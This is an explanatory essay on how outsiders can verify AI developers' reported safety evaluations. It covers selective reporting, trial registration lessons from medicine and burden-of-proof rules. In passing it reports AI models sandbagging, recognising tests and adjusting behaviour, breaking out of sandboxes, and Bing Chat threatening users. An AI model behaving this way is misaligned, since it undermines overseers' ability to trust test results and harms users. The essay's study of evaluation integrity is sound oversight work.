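# Burden of Proof and Verification of AI Developers' Reported Safety Evaluations

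## What does a developer claim when it reports a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, or a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its users. It can also examine whether a safeguard against such harm works. The company that trains the model, its developer, usually runs most of these tests itself. It also decides which results to write up and tends to publish them when it releases the model. Outsiders who want to rely on the results, such as customers, insurers and regulators, mostly have to trust the developer's account of how it got them.

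NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a typical test, in which researchers give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A test of hacking ability might consist of fifty break-in tasks, each checked automatically for success, and the result is the number of tasks the model completes. In red-teaming, testers try to get the model past its safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists this method alongside standard prompt tests. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare their performance. Developers use the results to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or postpone a release.

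Developers publish their safety evaluation results, and the rules for interpreting them, in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy that names the capabilities a developer regards as dangerous and the level at which each calls for stronger protection. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card accompanies a particular model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests of biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities by the threshold they bear on, and includes sections on safeguards and threat models. A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic explained in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that each of its Risk Reports covers all its models at the time of publication, while a system card describes how one new model changes that assessment, so a reader needs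 both to follow Anthropic's whole argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these policies, found that one framework contained no commitment to publish evaluation reports on the models the developer deploys.

Anthropic says it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself and outside testers contributed the rest. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests a similar split. It includes many of OpenAI's own tests and a few separate sections for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. UK AISI, Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testing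 has grown, but most public data on model safety still comes from the developers, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes.

### Five claims in one sentence

Take an invented report: "The model completed 7 of 50 dangerous tasks, so the risk is low." Anyone who accepts that sentence has accepted five separate claims:

1. The developer ran the test as it describes.
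2. The model it tested is the model now in use.
3. The testers did enough to bring out what the model can do.
4. The developer left out no relevant result.
5. Seven out of fifty is a good reason to call the risk low.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other four are true, and the evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to another.

Checking whether the test ran as described requires records: the tasks, the code that administered them, the settings (how many attempts, which tools, how much text the model could produce), the full transcripts and the scoring. With these, an outsider could recount the seven, but the developer holds nearly all the records unless an outside body ran the test. Reports can also contain honest mistakes. Anthropic corrected one test condition in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication, changing a limit of one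 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to an unlimited token budget. Readers of the first version had little chance of noticing the error. Tests also change. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) noted in the GPT-6 Astra change log that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and had added Astra's results on the new versions.

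*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, aims for enough detail that third parties can meaningfully assess an evaluation, though a detailed report can still be false. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of information a developer might share, from yes/no statements about its internal tests, to details of its methods, to complete transcripts. Complete transcripts would help evaluators verify the reported results and spot misleading ones, but they might also reveal hazardous information, so the paper suggests redacting sensitive material that is not central to the result.

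A developer's claim that it tested the model in use depends on which version it tested. During training a developer saves successive versions, or snapshots, and it may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic stated that its results came from the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specified otherwise. It specified otherwise for the automated chemical and biological tests, for which it ran several snapshots and a helpful-only version and reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test. That is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but the resulting scores may not describe any model that customers use. Products built on the same model can also have different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as Help Net Security reports, but when Fable blocks a high-risk request, an older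 model answers it, so a score for one product doesn't show how well the other's safeguards work.

To prove that it tested the same system it released, a developer would need a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a record of the instructions and safeguards wrapped around the model, and deployment logs showing that the same combination served users. All of this evidence is on the developer's own systems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes a question about whether the results came from a version different from the released one.

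Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Seven successes show that the model can do at least those seven tasks. The 43 failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused to try, or had poor tools and too few attempts. The published sentence fits two different models equally well. One has a 14 percent chance of success on each independent attempt at any task. It would solve about 7 of the 50 tasks with one attempt each and about 39 with ten, since the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or roughly 78 percent. The other always solves seven of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it would still solve 7 with ten attempts each.

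Evidence of adequate elicitation would include results with more attempts and better tools, and transcripts showing that the failures were real. The developer holds the transcripts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, in which the company had a model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Given access and time, outsiders can produce some of the evidence themselves, and a single stronger run that scores 20 out of 50 would show that the developer's effort fell short. But outsiders often lack time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra before release, and that it got four and cut the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary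 standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Completeness means that the report includes every relevant test the developer ran. Of the five properties, it is the hardest to check from outside. The developer may also have run the fifty tasks with better tools and got 20, or run a second set of tasks and got 30 out of 50, and the sentence would be the same. Proving completeness would require a full record of every run and some reason to believe that the record has no gaps, and only the developer could supply both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely has enough detail to show the precise test conditions, whether the conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outside involvement does not automatically settle the matter, because developers and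 evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

Declaring a gap in testing differs from selective reporting, in which a developer publishes favourable tests, settings or outcomes and leaves out others. For Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed that it ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming on chemical and biological risks. Its stated reason, which readers can assess and reject, was that Opus 5 did not advance beyond the company's stronger model, Mythos 5.

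The developer also claims that the test result supports its conclusion. Even a complete record of the test would not show what a score of seven means outside the test. Supporting the conclusion takes a threshold (ideally one the developer fixed beforehand), an account of how the tasks relate to real harm, comparisons with human experts, and evidence from actual use. The developer's knowledge is much less exclusive here than it is about the test itself, because virologists, security agencies and victims of past incidents also have relevant knowledge.

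The Opus 5 card shows how much judgement goes into this step. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.802 and 0.872, where Anthropic had set the threshold for notable capability at 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.59, against an expert average of 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene-synthesis companies, it succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method, where even a "low concern" result required all ten. Even with these results, Anthropic called it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied the protections it uses for models that it treats as having that capability. It also doubted that differences in the DNA score would carry over to comparable real-world tasks.

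A developer can also change its conclusion for reasons other than a score. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Models increasingly notice tests, which is a newer difficulty for safety evaluations. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its automated behavioural audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because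 without that estimate a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good behaviour in the transcripts.

### The legal vocabulary of proof

People arguing about whether to believe a developer often use the phrase "burden of proof", which is ambiguous. FindLaw's *Burden Of Proof*, a dictionary entry, notes that the concept covers both a burden of production and a burden of persuasion, and that people use the phrase for either one or for the standard of proof. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that AI companies and others who release systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It could have meant any of these.

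An ordinary lawsuit shows the difference between the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof. A customer hands a wool coat to a dry cleaner, gets it back with a scorch mark, and sues for carelessness. She starts with the burden of production, the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. Her evidence might be the ticket, the coat, and her testimony that it had no mark when she handed it over. If she brings nothing, the judge dismisses the case and the cleaner need not answer. She also has the burden of persuasion, which means she loses if the judge has heard everyone and still cannot tell what happened. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In a civil case it is usually "more likely than not". A prosecutor who charged the cleaner with burning the coat on purpose would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, so evidence that wins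 the civil case might not be enough to convict.

A presumption is a rule under which a court, once a party has proved one fact, treats another as true until someone brings evidence against it. If a customer proves that a coat went to the cleaner undamaged and came back scorched, many courts presume that the cleaner was careless. In many American courts, this shifts only the burden of production. The cleaner must present evidence of how its staff handled the coat, but if it does, the customer must still persuade the judge that the cleaner was careless. Elsewhere, the burden of persuasion shifts too, so the cleaner loses if the judge remains in doubt.

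The court must also put a price on the coat. Suppose the customer has no receipt, and a local rule sets compensation at ten times the cleaning charge unless she proves a higher value. This default value may be far from the true price, but it lets the court finish the case.

The same terms describe possible rules for "7 of 50". A rule that the developer must hand over its transcripts on request imposes a burden of production. If a regulator must treat the risk as high whenever the transcripts leave the question open, the developer also carries the burden of persuasion. A regulator applies a presumption if it accepts a test as genuine once an accredited laboratory has signed the log, unless someone shows otherwise. It uses a default value if it enters 50 out of 50 for any developer without an acceptable result. Several rules can apply to a single report, because a legal system can treat the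 claim about test conditions differently from the claim about risk.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

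An outside body can evaluate a model without verifying anything its developer has said. The startup Gray Swan writes its own tests for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs new models on them and publishes every result. If Gray Swan gave a model 50 tasks and the model completed 15, that would be useful evidence about the model, but it would not show that the developer's count of seven was false, since the tasks and settings differed. Verifying that count means rescoring the developer's transcripts, or checking that the fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the model in use.

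An auditor also needs a standard to check against. Suppose the developer's framework requires ten attempts at every task, on a version of the model without safeguards. The auditor would look at the records, perhaps interview the staff, and conclude whether the developer complied. Confidence in that conclusion should depend on the auditor's access, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance. If the standard is weak, a developer can pass the audit even though its test was poor. Certification, according to a definition that NTIA cites, adds a formal statement by an independent body that a system has met pre-established criteria.

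These terms are easy to confuse in a public promise. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices, NPR reports. Under the definitions above, a company could arguably keep that pledge by hiring an evaluator to study its practices, even if no one checked the figures in its system cards.

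## How does selective reporting happen, and does registering tests in advance stop it?

A developer can mislead its readers without publishing a single false number. If it tests a model many times and in many ways, it will have many true results, and it can publish the ones that suit it. Behind a report such as "7 of 50" lie at least six choices:

- which tests to report, when the developer has run several on the same danger
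- which version of the model to report
- which elicitation settings to report, for example one attempt at each task or ten
- how to score, for example whether a break-in that gets halfway counts as a success
- when to stop, because a developer can end testing after a reassuring result or carry on after an alarming one
- which outcome to put in the headline, such as the share of tasks completed or the gap between the model and a human expert

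These choices multiply, so three snapshots, two sets of tools and two scoring rules give twelve possible scores for the same fifty tasks, even if the developer never repeats a run. Uplift trials have hidden choices too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model specification, prompts, data preparation and analysis.

Selective reporting can happen without any intention to mislead. A team that gets an alarming score will look for a bug in the test and may well find one, but it has less reason to look when the score is reassuring. Automation could make this worse. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of systems that carry out research on their own, warns that a system with repeated access to test results while it refines and selects studies may favour work that merely looks good on the test data.

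### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose a model's true success rate on a set of dangerous tasks is 20 percent. A run of fifty tasks then produces ten successes on average, but luck moves the score up and down. If every attempt is independent, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seven or fewer is

P(X ≤ 7) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 7, or about 0.19.

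A developer that runs the test once and publishes the result will report 7 or fewer completed tasks about 19 percent of the time. If it instead runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score, the chance that all ten scores are above 7 is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 percent. The other 88 percent of the time, it can truthfully report that the model completed 7 tasks or fewer. About two times in three, it can report 6 or fewer.

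Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. A developer that repeats the test until it sees 7 or fewer will need about five runs on average. If it instead published all ten runs, the extra testing would help the reader, who would have results from 500 attempts. The chance that the ten runs would average 7 or fewer is less than one in a thousand.

The calculation assumes that results are independent between tasks and between runs, but in real tests they often aren't. A model that always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the rest scores 10 every time, so the developer gains nothing by rerunning the test. A model that always solves five tasks and has a one-in-nine chance at each of the other 45 also averages 10, but its lowest score in ten runs is 7 or less about 69 percent of the time. Faults that affect a whole run, such as a broken tool, have the opposite effect and make very low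 scores more common.

Selecting among different settings can lower the figure further, because some settings bring out less of what the model can do. Selection can also err on the side of caution. Where Anthropic reported the highest score among Opus 5's snapshots, luck would tend to make the model look more dangerous than it was.

### Evidence from AI testing

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI involves rankings of general capability, where companies want high scores, rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores AI models using votes from users, who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate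 leaderboard for models that handle images. Since companies did not have to publish the scores of unreleased versions, they could test many and release the best.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure what Meta gained. Instead, they ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. They also simulated the benefit of testing many variants, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

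LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation relied on an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that its rules let any company test several variants. The margins do overlap, but a company that picks the higher-scoring of two identical copies still benefits from chance alone, because the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one of them.

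LMArena's better argument is that votes keep coming in after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards its true value. Its September 2025 policy relies on this. Companies can still test several variants and get the results privately, but LMArena marks a pre-tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, had asked for every score to be published permanently. A system card gets no new votes, so the lucky 7 stays in the document unless someone runs the fifty tasks again.

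Counting hidden safety tests in the same way would be much harder, because developers run most of them on their own computers. Researchers can more easily measure what published reports leave out. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 percent of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure. For the 180 pairings of a model with a test that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

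For 98.2 percent of the pairings, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. These differences could reflect different settings as easily as selective reporting, and a reader can't tell which without knowing the settings.

Missing settings make selective reporting easier to hide, but they don't prove that anyone reported selectively. The collection also draws on leaderboards and community uploads, so it may lack settings that developers mentioned only in the text of a system card. Safety tests did comparatively well on one measure, with 0.8 percent of results coming only from the developer, compared with 15.1 percent for agentic tests, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. But many tests of hacking ability are agentic, so the two groups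 aren't clearly separate.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) comes closest to a side-by-side comparison of system cards, covering late-2025 models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. It judged OpenAI's sections on safety evaluation the most extensive and Anthropic's reporting the most granular. Across a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90 percent of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Even when a section is present, it can leave out the worst result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* excluded model cards from its scoring, partly because their depth varied even between models from the same company. That variation makes omissions hard to interpret, since a missing test may mean only that the company wrote a shorter card.

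Developers can also leave out what happens after release. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes, which would have helped other researchers but not the company's public relations.

### What audit cards ask for

One response is to require more context around each published result. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard set of disclosures for this purpose. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation, including one that a developer runs on its own model. Their card asks the writer to justify the methods, state the assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. It then asks for six kinds of information:

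- who the evaluators were, with their expertise and background
- what they tested and why, and what would make the result out of date
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how a reader can ask for a correction

For the invented test, a developer might disclose in the card that its own staff ran the fifty tasks in four days, with the model's safeguards on and one attempt at each task. A reader would then have good reason to treat seven as a low estimate.

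Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this list. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, though often in general terms, 12 stated assumptions, and seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only three described how the organisation had selected evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly discussed the people hired to provide a human comparison. None gave conditions under which its results would expire. Only 2 of 21 governance frameworks called for disclosure of evaluators' resources and access. The reports are older than today's system cards, and the scores measure how fully each report described its testing, not how good the testing was.

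An audit card makes a single result easier to interpret, but its six headings don't include a complete list of runs. A developer that ran a test ten times could honestly fill in a card for the lowest-scoring run and never mention the other nine. Staufer and colleagues also accept that checking a card's accuracy remains difficult.

### What registration did for medicine

Medical researchers are also tempted to hide bad results, and medicine's main remedy is registration. Before a trial produces results, the researchers enter its plan in a public database. They name a primary outcome, the measurement by which they will judge the treatment. Anyone can later compare the published article with the plan.

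Turner and colleagues measured the problem in 2008 by comparing journal articles on antidepressants with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their figures. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of them were published. Of the 36 others, which it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32 percent larger in the published trials.

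Readers could not have corrected for this by discounting every drug equally, because the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67 percent for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* later extended the sample to 105 trials and found ten negative trials that had been published as positive, because their authors had omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one.

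The researchers could see all this only because drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to win approval, so the regulator had the full list. Readers of an AI system card have no comparable list to check it against.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

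Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials might have reported success, not far from the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline. Every later trial registered and no earlier trial did, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. They found little change in how often trials used a placebo for comparison, which rules out one explanation, but routine heart care had improved and the institute had become more involved in running trials. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun. Such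 registration may still declare an outcome before publication, but that is a weaker safeguard than declaring it before anyone has seen the data.

Comparing registered trials with unregistered ones avoids the before-and-after problem. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89 percent) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64 percent). The unregistered group is small, and researchers who don't register may differ in other ways. Trials registered before their first outcomes were measured had favourable results less often than the rest (64 percent against 76 percent), but the difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

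The United States later made registration a legal duty for many trials through the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which also requires those responsible to post results, normally within 12 months of completion. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that a later rule allowed fines for failing to comply. Among trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that 10 of 101 had posted results before the law and 41 of 41 did after it. Before the law, 10 of the 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished and another 7 were published with misleading interpretations. Afterwards, all 6 such trials were published, 1 of them with a misleading interpretation. For the main trials of high-risk heart devices, *Registration, publication,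 and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* reports that the share with posted results rose from 15 to 84 percent.

These figures are encouraging, but six trials is very few. The companies also needed the regulator's approval to sell their products, which gave them a strong reason to comply.

Reporting was much worse where the law did not apply. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials in October 2020 that were more than 395 days past completion and had no results on the registry. By its count, US law required results from only four of them, though the paper describes this as an underestimate because a court had recently widened the law's reach. Registration alone did not make the universities report, but it let an outsider count the missing results, which nobody can do for a developer's safety tests.

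Registration doesn't guarantee an accurate article either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the published article in 74 percent of the late-stage trials they examined from leading journals. Companies can also publish a bad result in a form that hides it. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 23 of 74 antidepressant trials appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and just 12 percent of those articles examined the original question, whether the drug worked better than a placebo. An AI developer could similarly hide an alarming result on one set of hacking tasks by averaging it with results on several sets that are easy to pass.

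### A register of AI evaluations

A register of AI evaluations would work in much the same way. Before running the fifty tasks, the developer would file an entry with a body it does not control. The entry would specify the tasks, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the tools, the number of attempts and runs, the scoring rule and the stopping rule. It would also state the score above which the developer would no longer call the risk low. Afterwards the developer would add the result of every run, including abandoned ones, and explain any departure from the plan. Hazardous tasks could stay in a sealed entry, with a cryptographic commitment to show that nobody had altered it.

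Researchers already register their plans in advance for some studies of AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, registered its protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans. The protocol covered which papers to include and how to treat missing values, and the published version lists the deviations. The registration's time stamp is earlier than the paper's release as a preprint, but that alone doesn't show that the plan came before the results.

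*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals ask authors whether they registered their studies, and tell reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tested. It also recommends presenting unregistered work as exploratory or preliminary. Developers could label the results in their system cards the same way, but they publish the cards themselves, whereas a journal can refuse to publish an article. Advance registration is still very rare. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registration, and it was empty for all 635 tests in the collection.

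Registration would keep a developer from relying on an earlier lucky score of 7, provided it had to run the test again after registering and report that run. The new run would have the same 19 percent chance as any other of producing a score of 7 or lower. Registration does much less to prevent weak tests. A developer could register a plan with poor tools and one attempt per task, follow it exactly, and get a low score that is little evidence of what the model can do.

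Informal pilot runs make it easy to find such a plan. Engineers have good reasons to try out a test first, because scoring code has bugs and tools fail, and they shouldn't have to report each broken attempt as a finding. In medicine, the US reporting law similarly exempts first-phase drug trials and feasibility studies of devices, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. But a drug company can't secretly rehearse a trial on thousands of patients, since the patients and their hospitals would know. An AI developer can run all fifty tasks overnight on its own machines, look at the score and then decide what to register. *Evaluation Cards* would not catch this, because it asks only for information likely to appear in published documents and leaves pilot runs to registration systems.

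A register could record every run of a candidate model on the registered tasks, with a short reason for each run that the developer discards. The testing program would have to log these entries automatically because there would be so many, most of them about broken software. Alternatively, an outside body could keep the final tasks secret until the developer has registered its plan. The developer could still use other tasks to learn which settings produce low scores, but it could not practice on the final tasks. The second rule seems easier to enforce because the outside body knows when it handed over the tasks.

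Either rule needs some way to find tests that nobody registered. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants because Meta had tested them on someone else's website. If an outside body hosts a safety test, its server will also record each attempt. For tests on the developer's own machines, a reviewer could compare the register with records of computer use. If the register shows one run that took 200 processor-hours but the testing team's account shows 2,000, the developer would have to explain the other 1,800, enough for nine more runs. This would work best for long agentic tests and for extra training meant to bring out dangerous abilities. A short set of written questions uses too little computing power for a reviewer to distinguish it from a large company's other work.

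Logs can fill in some of the detail. If the testing software numbers its runs in order, a deleted run leaves a gap, unless the developer ran a second copy of the software elsewhere. Computer records may still show only that a job ran, not that the model scored 20 with better tools. An employee who saw that result could report it and tell a reviewer which logs to open. But few employees may know about any one test, and those who do would have to risk their jobs.

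## Who should carry the burden of proof, and how much evidence does it take?

Even if a perfect register of evaluations let a regulator see every run of every test, the regulator might still be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Somebody would then have to decide whether the developer may release it. One rule allows release unless an outsider shows that the model is dangerous, which puts the burden of persuasion on outsiders. The opposite rule puts that burden on the developer, which must hold the model back until it has shown that the model is safe enough.

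### Why developers?

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that developers have more information, resources and expertise than regulators, so it is more efficient to make them work out what adequate safety takes. They propose that developers submit safety cases, which lay out the developer's reasons for believing that its system is safe enough in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Readers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways often need a regulator to approve their safety case before they can get a licence.

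Developers can also run tests most easily. A developer can find out overnight whether ten attempts per task would raise a score of 7, while an outside evaluator first has to negotiate access and may get it for only a few days.

The developer also profits from the release, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If missing evidence counts in the developer's favour, it has a reason to stop testing early. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug companies have a strong motive to comply with the law because they can't sell a drug without approval. Large technology firms, by contrast, often budget for fines.

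In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. But a company can drop such an assumption whenever it likes, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends governance rules that make developers responsible for demonstrating safety.

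### Three objections

Critics reply that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, so a rule that requires proof amounts to a ban. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, raised a version of the critics' complaint that month, objecting that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, see related problems with copying drug approval. The product that needs approval is hard to define, and AI's harms may be too uncertain for anyone to estimate their odds reliably.

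This objection works against a demand for certainty, but other dangerous industries don't meet that standard either. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) notes that American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, which still allows some risk. Cato's complaint about the missing standard is harder to answer, because a developer can't meet a burden that nobody has defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to make developers apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently.

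A second objection is that proving safety has fixed costs, which favour large firms. If a full assessment costs $5 million, it adds 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. But *Certified Safe* (2024) put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million and rising, which already excludes most companies. A rule that covered only the most capable models would therefore fall mainly on firms that can afford it. The objection is stronger against a broad rule, or if dangerous models become cheap to train.

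I think the third objection is the most serious, because adjusting the standard doesn't remove it. A developer might meet its burden with fifty easy tasks, and official approval would then make the model look safer than the evidence warrants. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have accused safety cases of giving false assurance, and that inadequate ones might pass because reviewing them takes judgement. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Leaving the burden on outsiders wouldn't solve this problem, since a model would then pass without even the easy tasks.

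### Dividing the burden

A regulator can require developers to produce evidence without also making them lose every close case. Under U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. Section 295 of the U.S. patent statute goes further in disputes over secret manufacturing processes. Once the patent holder has made a threshold showing, the accused manufacturer must prove that it used a different process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues for similar treatment of AI developers in certain copyright cases, because they alone control the records of how they trained their models. Developers also have sole control over the records of most safety evaluations.

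For a model that could do only modest harm, a regulator might ask the developer for the complete test records and then have to make the case for restricting the model. Handing over existing logs costs far less than running new trials, so this rule would be easier on small firms. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which developers submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to block a release. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could have to supply the records and also carry the burden of persuasion.

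The standard of proof can also rise with the severity of the harm. As an example, Wasil and colleagues would require developers to keep the risk of an economic shock below 1 in 1,000, and the risk of a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. They don't derive these numbers from the costs of error, but those costs do suggest a way to choose a number.

### How low must the probability of danger be?

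Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss L, and withholding the model brings neither. The expected gain from release is

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is above zero when

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. A loss nine times the benefit gives a limit of 10 percent, and a loss 999 times the benefit gives 0.1 percent.

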